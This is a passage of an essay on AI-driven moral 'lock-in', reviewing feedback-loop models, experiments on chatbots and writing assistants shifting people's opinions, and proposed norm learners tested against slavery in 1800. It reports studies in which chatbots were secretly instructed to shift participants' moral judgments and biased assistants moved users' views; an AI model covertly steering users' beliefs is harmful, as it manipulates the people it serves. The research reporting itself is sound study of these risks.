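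A temporary delay can still end in lock-in if something else fixes a society's values in the meantime. Suppose a government writes the majority's view into a constitution in year 40, and machines will enforce it forever. Without the learner, refusers would have been the majority for 15 years by then. With the learner and s at 0.03, they would be nine years short of a majority, and the constitution would protect the sugar trade.

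People use "lock-in" for everything from an out-of-date language model to the permanent rule of one ideology. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warns of a milder form, "value-lock", in which technology built on a language model reinforces older, less inclusive views. Social movements succeed partly by changing how people describe the world, and a model trained before the change keeps the old descriptions. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write or update articles about earlier ones.

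Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up. Retraining is now routine, so that part of their argument is out of date. Retraining helps less when the press ignores a movement, because such a movement leaves little text to learn from, and developers' filters may remove some of that text. One large collection of web text excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected this to reduce the influence of websites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

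Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, called the same risk "value lock-in" and added the feedback loop. One of their examples is a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who get married and have children. If people pick up that definition and use it in their own writing, it becomes more common in the text that trains the next model. Some systems also exaggerate a norm before anyone repeats it. They always choose the most probable next word, so a definition that 60% of writers use could appear in every answer. Weidinger and colleagues recommend updating models continually with newer text. This keeps a model current, but the feedback continues because the newer text includes whatever the older model encouraged people to write.

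Writers concerned with the very long-term future use "lock-in" to mean something much more drastic. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered". *What is lock-in* describes a version from the physicist Jess Riedel's 2021 notes, which imagines that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, might become the world's single highest decision-maker. If its values never changed, they would be locked in.

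In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman say that global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold becomes much narrower, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that range. By this definition, a society could keep changing after lock-in, but only within limits that people could have predicted.

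MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), however, he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society's values at any time but never do. One of his examples is a government that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution. The government lets it control the police and the army's robots, stores copies of it in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted.

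Common norms could also become entrenched without a frequency learner. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children. He warns that they might use this power to lock in their existing moral norms, which could stall moral progress if it depends on new generations forming their own views. Adults can also change their minds, as many did about interracial marriage, but people who could choose their own beliefs might choose never to change them. Forethought lists this as a separate danger.

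Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that something can last forever without keeping its values. Cities, firms and clubs outlive their founders and often come to value quite different things, and even software that nobody deletes changes and decays. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's lock-in scenario requires a power with stable values to take over the world, which he thinks unlikely. A frequency learner that keeps retraining has no stable values to preserve. It could keep a society's practices fixed only for as long as its own influence kept the majority following them.

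### A loop that multiplies confidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tried to show mathematically how a feedback loop could trap a whole population in a false belief. Their model has N agents, one of them an AI and the rest people who talk only to the AI. All of them try to estimate the same unknown number, μ. In each period, every agent measures μ with some random error and averages its own measurements so far to get a private estimate.

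Each person then combines the private estimate with the belief that the AI reports, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The result is the person's aggregate belief. The AI forms its aggregate belief in the same way, from its own measurements and everybody's aggregate beliefs. Precision here is one divided by the variance, and it adds up:

new precision = precision of private estimate + trust × precision of the beliefs received

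The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A value of 0 means the agent ignores the other's belief, and 1 means it gives that belief as much weight as its own. The one mistake people make in this model is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence. That belief already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the inflated result and sends it back to them.

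Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence already in circulation by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both trust weights at 0.2, the multiplier is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4. After five trips the first measurements carry 4⁵, or 1,024, times their proper weight, while new measurements have only been adding up one at a time. With both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the echo dies away. Qiu and colleagues prove that the change happens at a multiplier of exactly 1:

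(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1: each agent's aggregate belief converges to μ with probability 1

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1: each agent's aggregate belief converges to μ with probability 0

The paper's statement of this theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, but the proof is about the aggregate belief. The private estimate is a plain average of independent measurements, so it approaches μ whatever the AI does. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when the multiplier was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

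With 100 people, trust weights slightly above 0.1 cross the threshold, and chat models have hundreds of millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person usually falls as the group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier equals λ₂. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

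The theorem also does not give the size of the error. A group that settles on 10.01 when the truth is 10 has converged to a false belief, but the error is small.

Applying the model to slavery assumes that μ stands for a true answer, and a relativist would deny that there is one. It also assumes that people's own measurements are right on average. Free Southerners shared an interest in keeping slavery, so most of them could have reached the wrong answer without any AI. A loop would have made them more certain of it and less responsive to later evidence. The model also doesn't explain why the error would favour common practice, because the group gets stuck near whatever its first measurements suggested, and these could have favoured reform.

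### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with sentences. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The opinions covered four subjects, including whether population decline is good for young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court when she was ill. The same model also played an authority that read everyone's opinion and reported one of its own. The 100 simulated people then revised theirs.

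Another model represented each opinion as a number from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began divided, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were around 0.9. On every subject the group ended close to 0.1 or 0.9, and eight runs gave the same pattern.

The instructions made this outcome likely. They described the authority as having expertise and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. The authority had to pick one opinion from those already in the group. No agent came across new evidence, and none held out against the others as the confederates did in Centola's naming experiment. The simulation shows what a loop could do to very deferential people, but not what it would do to a population that includes campaigners.

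The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model listed the concepts that came up, about 5.4 million, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

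To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest cluster that contained both. The score is 1 if a typical pair shares only the root of the tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. At 0.5, the smallest cluster containing a typical pair holds roughly 2,300 of the 5.4 million concepts.

If the models were making their users' ideas more alike, diversity should have fallen over time. It should also have begun to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. The results for the value-laden concepts were mixed:

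| Test | Change in diversity | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell | Below 0.05 |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5-turbo | Rose | Below 0.05 |
| Trend at each of three version changes | Turned downwards | Below 0.05 each time |
| The most active 1% of users, after version changes | Fell | 0.07 |

On this measure, the trend for GPT-3.5-turbo was downward only when the researchers restored the conversations that looked automated and counted every concept. In the comparison of the most active users, which controlled for user identity, language, date and several other factors, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures tried, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. Among people who used the models less, diversity rose with use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers were discovering more things to do with a chatbot, and that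 people who found it unhelpful were leaving.

They call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity dropped at the version changes. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. The score measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, and this is a larger problem for the freezing claim. If half the users defended the death penalty and half opposed it, and a year later all of them defended it, both years' conversations would contain the same concept, so the score might not change.

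### Whether people's moral opinions follow a machine's

Experiments give better evidence on opinions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel and colleagues gave people advice on whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others on a track below, then asked for their own judgment. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT and saw an argument for it, 70% thought the push was right when the advice favoured pushing, compared with 27% when the advice opposed it. Leaving out the argument made no real difference, since 77% still approved when advised to push. Advice attributed to a human moral advisor had about the same effect.

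A bare verdict was enough, which matters because a frequency learner can report that an act is common but has no argument to offer. Human advice had an equal effect, which suggests that the London grocer would have trusted a machine no more than another grocer. Few people ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so their opinions about it may be easier to change than opinions about something they do every week.

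In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked at how long the influence lasts. The 53 participants were young people who answered advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower any rating above five and raise any below it. For four other acts, a second chatbot kept the conversation away from morality.

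| Chatbot's aim | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgements (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgements (26 of them) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No influence (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. The attempt had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

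The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this drift because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. Their chatbot was meant to persuade, though, and a learner that only reports what is common might have less effect.

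*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, found influence that faded more easily. A robot teammate's moral advice influenced people as much as a human advisor's, but people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard something different. The study concludes that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities permanently. In the sugar example, this is like households going back to refusing on their own, so the delay is slight. A system that people consult every day might have a more lasting effect than either experiment could detect.

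Machines can also influence opinion without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found the same on other important issues, in two experiments with 2,582 people who received biased suggestions for completing their sentences.

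Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task, but that "nothing helped". Yet *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI while classifying tissue samples. Warnings may have worked there because a tissue sample has a right answer, which someone who distrusts the AI can look for. A person who knows that a suggestion about a social issue is biased still does not know what they would have written without it.

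Writing with an AI assistant can also change the behaviour that later models learn from, because what people write can become training data. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions in which the assistant was positive about the subject for some people and critical for others. The topics in the finished texts followed the assistant's suggestions, though imperfectly. Someone who writes about the topics an assistant suggests may leave out an objection they would otherwise have thought of, and the next model then has one fewer example of it to learn from.

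Some evidence suggests that this makes different cultures' writing more alike. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which AI suggestions pulled writing towards Western norms, so that Indian writers described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. This is a change in how people describe their customs, and it does not show that they came to share Western views of right and wrong. Direct evidence that AI has made people's moral views more uniform remains thin.

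Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces at a time and asked whether they looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI then gave the opposite answer, people changed theirs 33% of the time. As a rough calculation for the steering model, if refusers of slave-grown sugar gave way as readily, and permanently, s would reach its critical value with the system advising only about 12% of them each year (0.12 × 0.33 = 0.04). But someone who has given up sugar because of how planters treat slaves has a much stronger reason to hold to that decision than people judging faces have to hold to their first answer.

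### What could keep norms moving

Competition between systems helps a reform if the systems disagree. Suppose that several systems together still steer 5% of London's households each year, but that a fraction f of those households are steered towards refusing the sugar. While they are in the minority, the refusers now approach:

x = (1 − s)d / s + f = 38% + f

They become the majority if f is more than 12%. A single system trained by abolitionists with about an eighth of the total influence could achieve this. If every company trained its system on the same majority, f would be zero and having many companies would make no difference.

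A single developer could get the same result through exploration, by recommending the less common practice in more than 12% of the cases where its system changes somebody's choice. This would also help harmful minority practices. A practice with no appeal of its own would settle at 12% of households instead of dying out. In 1907 such a system would have recommended compulsory sterilisation to some hospital directors only because it was rare.

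Developers could also train a separate learner for each group. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but small ones may be better for a reform. A learner trained on Pennsylvania's Quakers after 1776 would have steered them away from slaveholding, while one trained on Charleston's planters encouraged it. The Quakers would have kept their norm but had more trouble spreading it to Charleston.

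Experience that does not come through a machine works against the loop. It gives people a reason to discount the machine's verdict, which lowers λ₂ in the Bayesian model, and it wins campaigners new supporters, which raises d in the steering model. One example is seeing the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which did not depend on what most Londoners thought about sugar. People may also discount a verdict just because it comes from a machine. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had. This discounting protects people only when they know the source, and participants often could not tell whether a human or a machine had written a justification.

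MacAskill wants societies to protect competition between values on a much larger scale. According to Hanson's review of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill favours political experiments, free speech and rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that people can debate for centuries before they settle anything permanently. MacAskill admits the paradox that societies would have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because a central power strong enough to regulate competition between values could also end it. Hanson also expects values to converge faster under such a power than under open competition. A regulator that required AI developers to explore minority views would raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since somebody would have to decide which minorities counted.

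## Norm learners that could condemn a common practice

Counting behaviour cannot settle which minorities a norm learner should learn from. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several ways to judge an act morally without relying on how common it is. One way to compare them is to imagine applying each in the United States in 1800, using only the evidence available that year. New York had passed a gradual emancipation law the year before, but 893,602 of the country's 5,308,483 people were still enslaved. For each method, it matters whether it would have condemned slavery and what its designer would have had to assume.

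### Axioms that evidence cannot overrule

The computer scientist Taylor Olson wants machines to learn manners from the people around them, but not basic morality. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) starts with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and withdrew the same day because it had picked up bigoted remarks from users. Olson argues that any true moral belief a system like Tay acquires is due only to luck in its data.

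Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, compares such a system to Gullible Joe, a philosopher's example of a man who believes whatever his friends say. They tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if they were right, Joe would not know it, because he would have believed them just as readily if they were wrong. A learner that rejected slavery only because Quakers had trained it would be in the same position.

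Olson's remedy is a short list of axioms that no amount of testimony can overrule:

- do not restrict an agent's freedom
- do not act unfairly
- do not prevent access to necessary resources
- do not harm an agent
- do not lie
- do not break an agreement
- help other agents

Faced with a question, the system first tries to prove an answer from these axioms and its background knowledge of the world. It adopts other people's opinion only if it finds no proof. The main rule of proof is:

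if x implies y, and y is forbidden, then x is forbidden

The system's knowledge base contains the axioms that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so the system forbids kicking a dog however many people recommend it. Where the axioms don't apply, the system combines people's statements into a lower and an upper estimate of how well those statements support a norm, and accepts the norm if the midpoint is at least 0.9.

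Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested an earlier version, without the axioms on lying and agreements. They took 133 descriptions of misbehaviour from psychological studies of the difference between moral and conventional rules, the distinction that Turiel had tested on children. They then trained the system in an "Inverted World", where everyone reverses the usual verdicts and says that people should hit one another, eat with their fingers and talk back to teachers. A good system should adopt the odd table manners and reject the violence. Without duplicates, 109 test items remained:

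| Correct answers after training in the Inverted World | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral items that rest on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral items that rest on the obligation to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system made its single mistake on conventions because it linked talking back to a teacher with harm. Its failures on helping have a deeper cause, which is that a duty to help does not imply a duty to help in every specific way, whereas a ban on harm covers every specific way of harming someone. The system could not derive "help someone who is injured" from "help other agents", so it accepted its neighbours' instruction not to help.

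In 1800 these axioms would have condemned slavery, whatever the townspeople thought, if the knowledge base stated that enslaved people are agents and that owning them restricts their freedom. Nobody could seriously deny that owning people restricts their freedom, but whether enslaved people count as agents depends on who enters the facts. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that American law treated slaves partly as persons and partly as property, so an engineer who copied the law would have entered both. A knowledge base that counts dogs as agents could hardly leave out human beings. But it would probably include cattle and horses too, and the axiom on freedom would then condemn nearly every farm in the country for keeping livestock.

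The background knowledge can also contain moral opinions. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base for the experiment. One rule classifies banishing people because of a disability as discrimination, which many people in 1800 would have disputed. A Charleston engineer of that time would have written different rules, perhaps including one that classified slavery as protection. Olson acknowledges that deciding what counts as harm takes a lot of knowledge about the world.

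Even with the right facts, the system would have given bad advice about fugitive slaves. It would have forbidden returning them, because that restricts their freedom. But it cannot derive specific duties to help, so it would have learned from most of the people around it that hiding them was wrong. Because the axiom against lying has no exceptions, the system would also have forbidden a householder to mislead a slave catcher.

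Olson takes seriously the objection that axioms merely give the people who write them a higher status than everyone else, and replies that very abstract axioms depend less on the outlook of one society. In the dissertation, Olson adds that people writing axioms should choose as if they did not know their own place in society, an idea borrowed from Rawls, but concedes that this may not fully answer the objection. More recently, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, turn to agents that plan around norms as they change. Testimony must not change the axioms, so a mistaken axiom, such as one protecting every kind of property that the law recognised in 1800, would be much harder to correct than a mistaken custom.

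### Learning from blame and from reasons

A learner could watch which acts people praise or punish instead of which ones they perform. Leibo and colleagues define norms by these reactions, so that a behaviour is normative when people throughout a society customarily encourage it or discourage the alternative. They call this encouragement or discouragement a sanction, and it can be anything from a prison sentence to a frown. Complaining to a friend about the prime minister's conduct does nothing to the prime minister, but the friend learns how a prime minister is expected to behave.

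Tracking sanctions fixes one of the worst faults of the threshold rule. Few people keep bees, practise medicine or preach, but nobody punishes them for it, so a learner that tracks sanctions would permit all three. Such a learner would have done much less for enslaved people. Under South Carolina's slave code of 1740, still in force in 1800, the fine was £100 for teaching a slave to write and £700 for wilfully murdering one. Owning people carried no fine, so the learner would have permitted it. If it took the size of a fine as a measure of wrongness, it would also have concluded that murdering an enslaved person was seven times as bad as teaching one to write.

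Leibo and colleagues say in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that norms need not be fair or efficient, and they give slavery as an example of a social order that people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. They also conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms. A machine that worked as their theory describes would therefore have accepted slavery in Charleston. They offer the theory to explain how norms work, and do not claim that following norms leads to moral truth.

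On this theory, a reason justifies a conclusion only by the standards of some group. If a congregation treats a biblical instruction to servants as settling whether a practice is acceptable, then it does settle the question for that congregation, though a Quaker meeting that gave more weight to conscience could reject the same argument. A learner might therefore look for bad arguments behind a practice instead of relying on people's disapproval, but it would first have to choose which group's standards to judge the arguments by. This is the problem of the reference class again.

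A designer could also treat some sanctions as evidence against the practice they protect. South Carolina would not have needed to punish enslaved people for leaving a plantation without permission if they had been content to stay. But the fact that people want to do what a law forbids does little to show that the law is wrong, since some people also want to burgle houses. The designer would have to add a moral premise, such as that nobody may be forced to work for another person's profit. With that premise, the statutes of 1800 were enough to condemn slavery.

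Leibo and colleagues doubt that AI developers should look for a single correct morality. They think courts, legislatures and shared customs hold societies together by letting people live with deep disagreement. They also think each decision about a shared AI system creates losers, who need a reason to stay involved. Their advice is sensible when the losers can take part. But enslaved people in 1800 could not vote, and Southern courts did not let them testify against white people, so those institutions could keep the peace among everyone else while slavery continued.

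### Giving more weight to those who bear the costs

In "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices" (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked what had corrected white Americans' moral errors about slavery, and concluded that the usual methods of moral philosophy had done little. Abolitionists appealed to the golden rule and to the equality of souls before God, but their opponents accepted both principles and disputed how they applied. In 1850, the South Carolina minister James Henley Thornwell argued that the golden rule required a master to treat slaves as he would have a right to be treated if he were a slave, which on Thornwell's reading meant treating them kindly but not freeing them.

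Asking slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves failed for the same reason. So did the method Rawls favoured, of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' assumptions about race, authority and the Bible. This is a serious problem for Olson's approach, since a machine with the axiom "do not harm an agent" would have started from something nearly every slaveholder already believed.

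Anderson thinks that resistance by Black Americans did more. People who escaped, published accounts of their lives, petitioned and later fought for the Union were claiming freedom and also displaying abilities that defenders of slavery said they lacked. Their actions provided a kind of evidence that an argument from first principles could not.

Some of that evidence existed in 1800. Olaudah Equiano's account of his enslavement had been in print for 11 years. That January, Absalom Jones and about 70 other free Black men in Philadelphia petitioned Congress to act against the slave trade and the kidnapping of free people, and to prepare the way for emancipation. The House of Representatives voted 85 to 1 to give no encouragement to the parts of the petition that requested laws it thought the Constitution prohibited. A learner that counted the votes would have sided with the majority, while one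 that gave special weight to people living under slavery, or at risk of it, would have started with the petition.

How much extra weight would it have needed? Suppose that every enslaved person objected to slavery and every free person defended it, and that the learner counts each enslaved person's view w times:

share of weighted opinion against slavery = (w × 893,602) / (w × 893,602 + 4,414,881)

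This passes one half when w is above 4.94, so with a weight of five, the learner would have condemned slavery even if no free person had objected. If 20% of free people had also objected, a weight of three would have been enough.

The method therefore passes the test, but the designer has to decide who counts as harmed. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slaveholders and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. A learner that likewise treated the slaveholders as the ones suffering a loss would have given them the extra weight. The designer needs a rule that separates the harm a practice does from the losses caused by ending it, and a way to discount complaints like a burglar's about being in prison.

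Some of those harmed by a practice, such as pigs or people who will live two centuries from now, cannot testify against it. Laws against cruelty to animals and children exist, so resistance by victims cannot be the only thing that corrects moral errors. Anderson's case also covers only one country. In Britain, where slavery was practised overseas, free campaigners using moral arguments played a larger part, and the political scientist Neta Crawford has argued in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments helped to end both slavery and colonial rule.

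What changes a slaveholder's mind also differs from what should determine a machine's verdict. Anderson's evidence concerns people who profited from slavery or lived among those who did. A machine has no such stake in slavery, so an argument that failed to persuade Thornwell might still affect its verdict, but only if the machine had not already learned from people like Thornwell how to weigh arguments.

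### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to correct people's opinions before relying on them. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* quotes his definition, which begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds that we would also be more like the people we wish we were and have grown up further together. The AI would act on these improved wishes where they agreed.

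Better information would have removed some defences of slavery in 1800. Thomas Jefferson wrote in the 1780s that he suspected Black people of being inferior in reason. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, sent Jefferson an almanac he had calculated and a letter criticising him for holding slaves. Someone who knew everything relevant would have dropped the suspicion. But a planter might have known all the facts and still preferred to keep the income. The outcome would then depend on whether he wished to be more just or only richer.

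If the planters' improved wishes still supported slavery, they would have conflicted with the wishes of the people they enslaved. The AI would have had no shared wish to carry out, and slavery would presumably have continued. Leibo and colleagues object to the whole scheme on similar grounds, because they think it treats every moral disagreement as a misunderstanding that more knowledge or time would clear up. Yudkowsky's essay tells a story in which religious fundamentalists, about to finish the first superintelligent AI, consider that an atheist might have built it first. Each side comes to accept the other's reasons for not imposing its own morality. Leibo and colleagues doubt that real disagreements would end so easily.

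Nobody has built such a system, so we don't know what it would have concluded in 1800. A crude version is easy to build by asking a language model what people would think if they were wiser. But a model trained on Charleston's newspapers would have learned its idea of wisdom from them, and its answer might have been that wiser Northerners would stop interfering with slavery.

Yudkowsky himself suggested a test for this kind of failure in a 2007 essay, "Archimedes's Chronophone". He imagines a telephone to Archimedes, the mathematician of ancient Syracuse, that transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of the caller's words. If a caller recommends votes for women because the caller's society regards that as good government, Archimedes hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because that is what his own society regards as good government. To tell Archimedes something new, a caller has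 to use a way of thinking that would also lead beyond the accepted views of the caller's own time.

Most of the methods above would give Archimedes bad advice over this telephone. He would hear both "do what is common" and "do what nobody punishes" as endorsements of slavery. Extending recent trends would lead him to adopt whatever views Greek opinion was moving towards. An axiom against slavery would do no better if its author included it because everybody now agrees with it, since Archimedes would instead hear something that everybody in Syracuse agreed with.

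The rule "Give extra weight to those who bear the costs" does better, because a learner could have asked enslaved people in Syracuse. A method that weighs arguments on both sides might also have succeeded. Aristotle defended slavery, but he reported that some people thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust. The case against slavery was available more than two thousand years before most governments accepted it, but a learner would have needed a reason to prefer it to the more popular view.

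### Writing the values down

A developer could instead tell the system directly what is right. Kenward and Sinclair think this would cause two problems, one of which is legitimacy. A company that reflects prevailing norms can claim a sort of democratic backing, even if it has to favour some people's norms over others'. But an engineer who picks one progressive set of values from among many is imposing the outlook of a small group.

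This objection is much weaker for 1800. Enslaved people elected none of the members of the House that voted 85 to 1, although the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when it allotted seats. Prevailing norms had little democratic backing from the people they harmed most. But the engineers would not have been representative either, and there is no reason to assume they would have been abolitionists. The men who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 also set out to state principles for a whole country, and they barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808.

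The other problem is how people react to being told they are wrong. Psychologists have found that people often belittle those who seem morally better than they are, partly to protect their own self-image. This "do-gooder derogation" is more likely when people want to do what the advice forbids, when they think the adviser is claiming the moral high ground, or when the adviser seems hypocritical. Kenward and Sinclair point out that a machine built to hold advanced values appears by design to claim the moral high ground, and may seem hypocritical because its own rules do not apply to it.

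People also discount the views of groups they do not belong to, and sometimes hold their original opinion more firmly after hearing an opponent argue against it. A machine is about as far outside the group as an adviser can be. Kenward and Sinclair mention the British protests of 2020 against what the prime minister called a "mutant" algorithm, which assigned school-leavers' exam grades. They say they found no research on do-gooder derogation towards machines giving moral advice. Krügel and colleagues' later experiment is reassuring on one point, because advice from ChatGPT influenced moral judgements about as much as advice from a human. But the participants did not stand to lose property or income by accepting the advice, as plantation owners did when slavery was challenged.

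Kenward and Sinclair also think that machines lack the most persuasive methods. Social movements win people over by setting an example and making sacrifices, while a machine can do little more than offer sensible reasons. This fits Anderson's account of slavery, in which the conduct of Black Americans achieved what argument had not.

AI companies now publish documents that set out the values they want their models to have, and some address the possibility that present-day morality is mistaken. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's errors or by those of Claude's time and place. The constitution allows Claude to reach new and controversial conclusions when discussing ethics, but in its actions Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour and treat a conclusion that seriously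 conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

A model with the same instructions in 1800 could have told a merchant that slavery was unjust and explained why. Whether it would have helped the merchant draw up a bill of sale for a slave depends on which shared values it consulted. Most people already condemned cruelty and theft, and an abolitionist could have argued that slavery was both. But most free people also accepted the owner's right to property, so the model might have distrusted its own argument against slavery. Such caution guards against the great harm a model could do by acting on every surprising moral argument, but it would have left most of the work of abolition to people.

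OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) instructs its models to present the main perspectives fairly on contested moral questions, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. A model following this instruction today would condemn slavery, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) forbids it. In 1800 no such declaration existed and slavery was contested, so the same instruction would have produced a balanced summary of both sides. A model would now give the same kind of summary for a practice that people only later come to regard as a violation of human rights.

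### Marking the answers

Every comparison with 1800 uses present-day moral views as the standard. Condemning slavery counts as a pass because nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong. An examiner in Charleston in 1800 could have run the same tests and failed every system that passed here.

The Inverted World experiment has a small version of this problem. Where the original psychological studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral or a conventional matter, Olson and Forbus changed the label to agree with their axioms, so the axioms were partly tested against labels chosen to fit them. This makes the score weaker evidence that the axioms correctly separate morality from convention, but it does not affect the finding that they stopped the system from learning that hitting people is good.

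Suppose that one method tracks what is really right and another tracks whatever people believe in 2026. On slavery and segregation, both give the same verdict:

P(pass | tracks what is right) / P(pass | tracks the beliefs of 2026) = 1 / 1 = 1

The two methods differ only where people in 2026 are wrong, and an examiner from 2026 would misgrade those answers, so a pass gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

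Restricting the system to evidence from 1800 helps by keeping out modern opinion, but its designer still knows that slavery was later judged wrong. The designer chooses the axioms, the facts about who is an agent and the weight on each group's testimony, and can keep adjusting them until the system condemns slavery. If 20 designs each had an even chance of condemning slavery, about ten would pass by luck. If each design also had to pass four more cases, and the cases were independent, the expected number would fall to 20 / 2⁵, or about 0.6. The cases usually aren't independent. Slavery, segregation and bans on interracial marriage all harmed people whom the majority had excluded, so a design that sided with excluded groups would pass on all three.

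A better test would include practices that people once campaigned against and most now accept. Edward Jenner published his account of smallpox vaccination in 1798, and opponents soon objected to putting matter from a cow into a human body. A system that condemned whatever attracted sincere protest would have correctly condemned slavery but also wrongly condemned vaccination. Researchers could also fix a design first and then have someone else choose the cases. These steps would expose a method that condemns too much or that its designer has fitted to one famous example, although researchers would still be scoring the method against present-day moral judgments.

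Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who staged protests against slaveholders in his church, also refused to eat meat because he objected to killing animals. People now agree that he was right about slavery, decades before most of his church came to the same view, but they still disagree about meat. If a machine had reached both conclusions in 1800, a test based on today's consensus would count only the one about slavery as correct.
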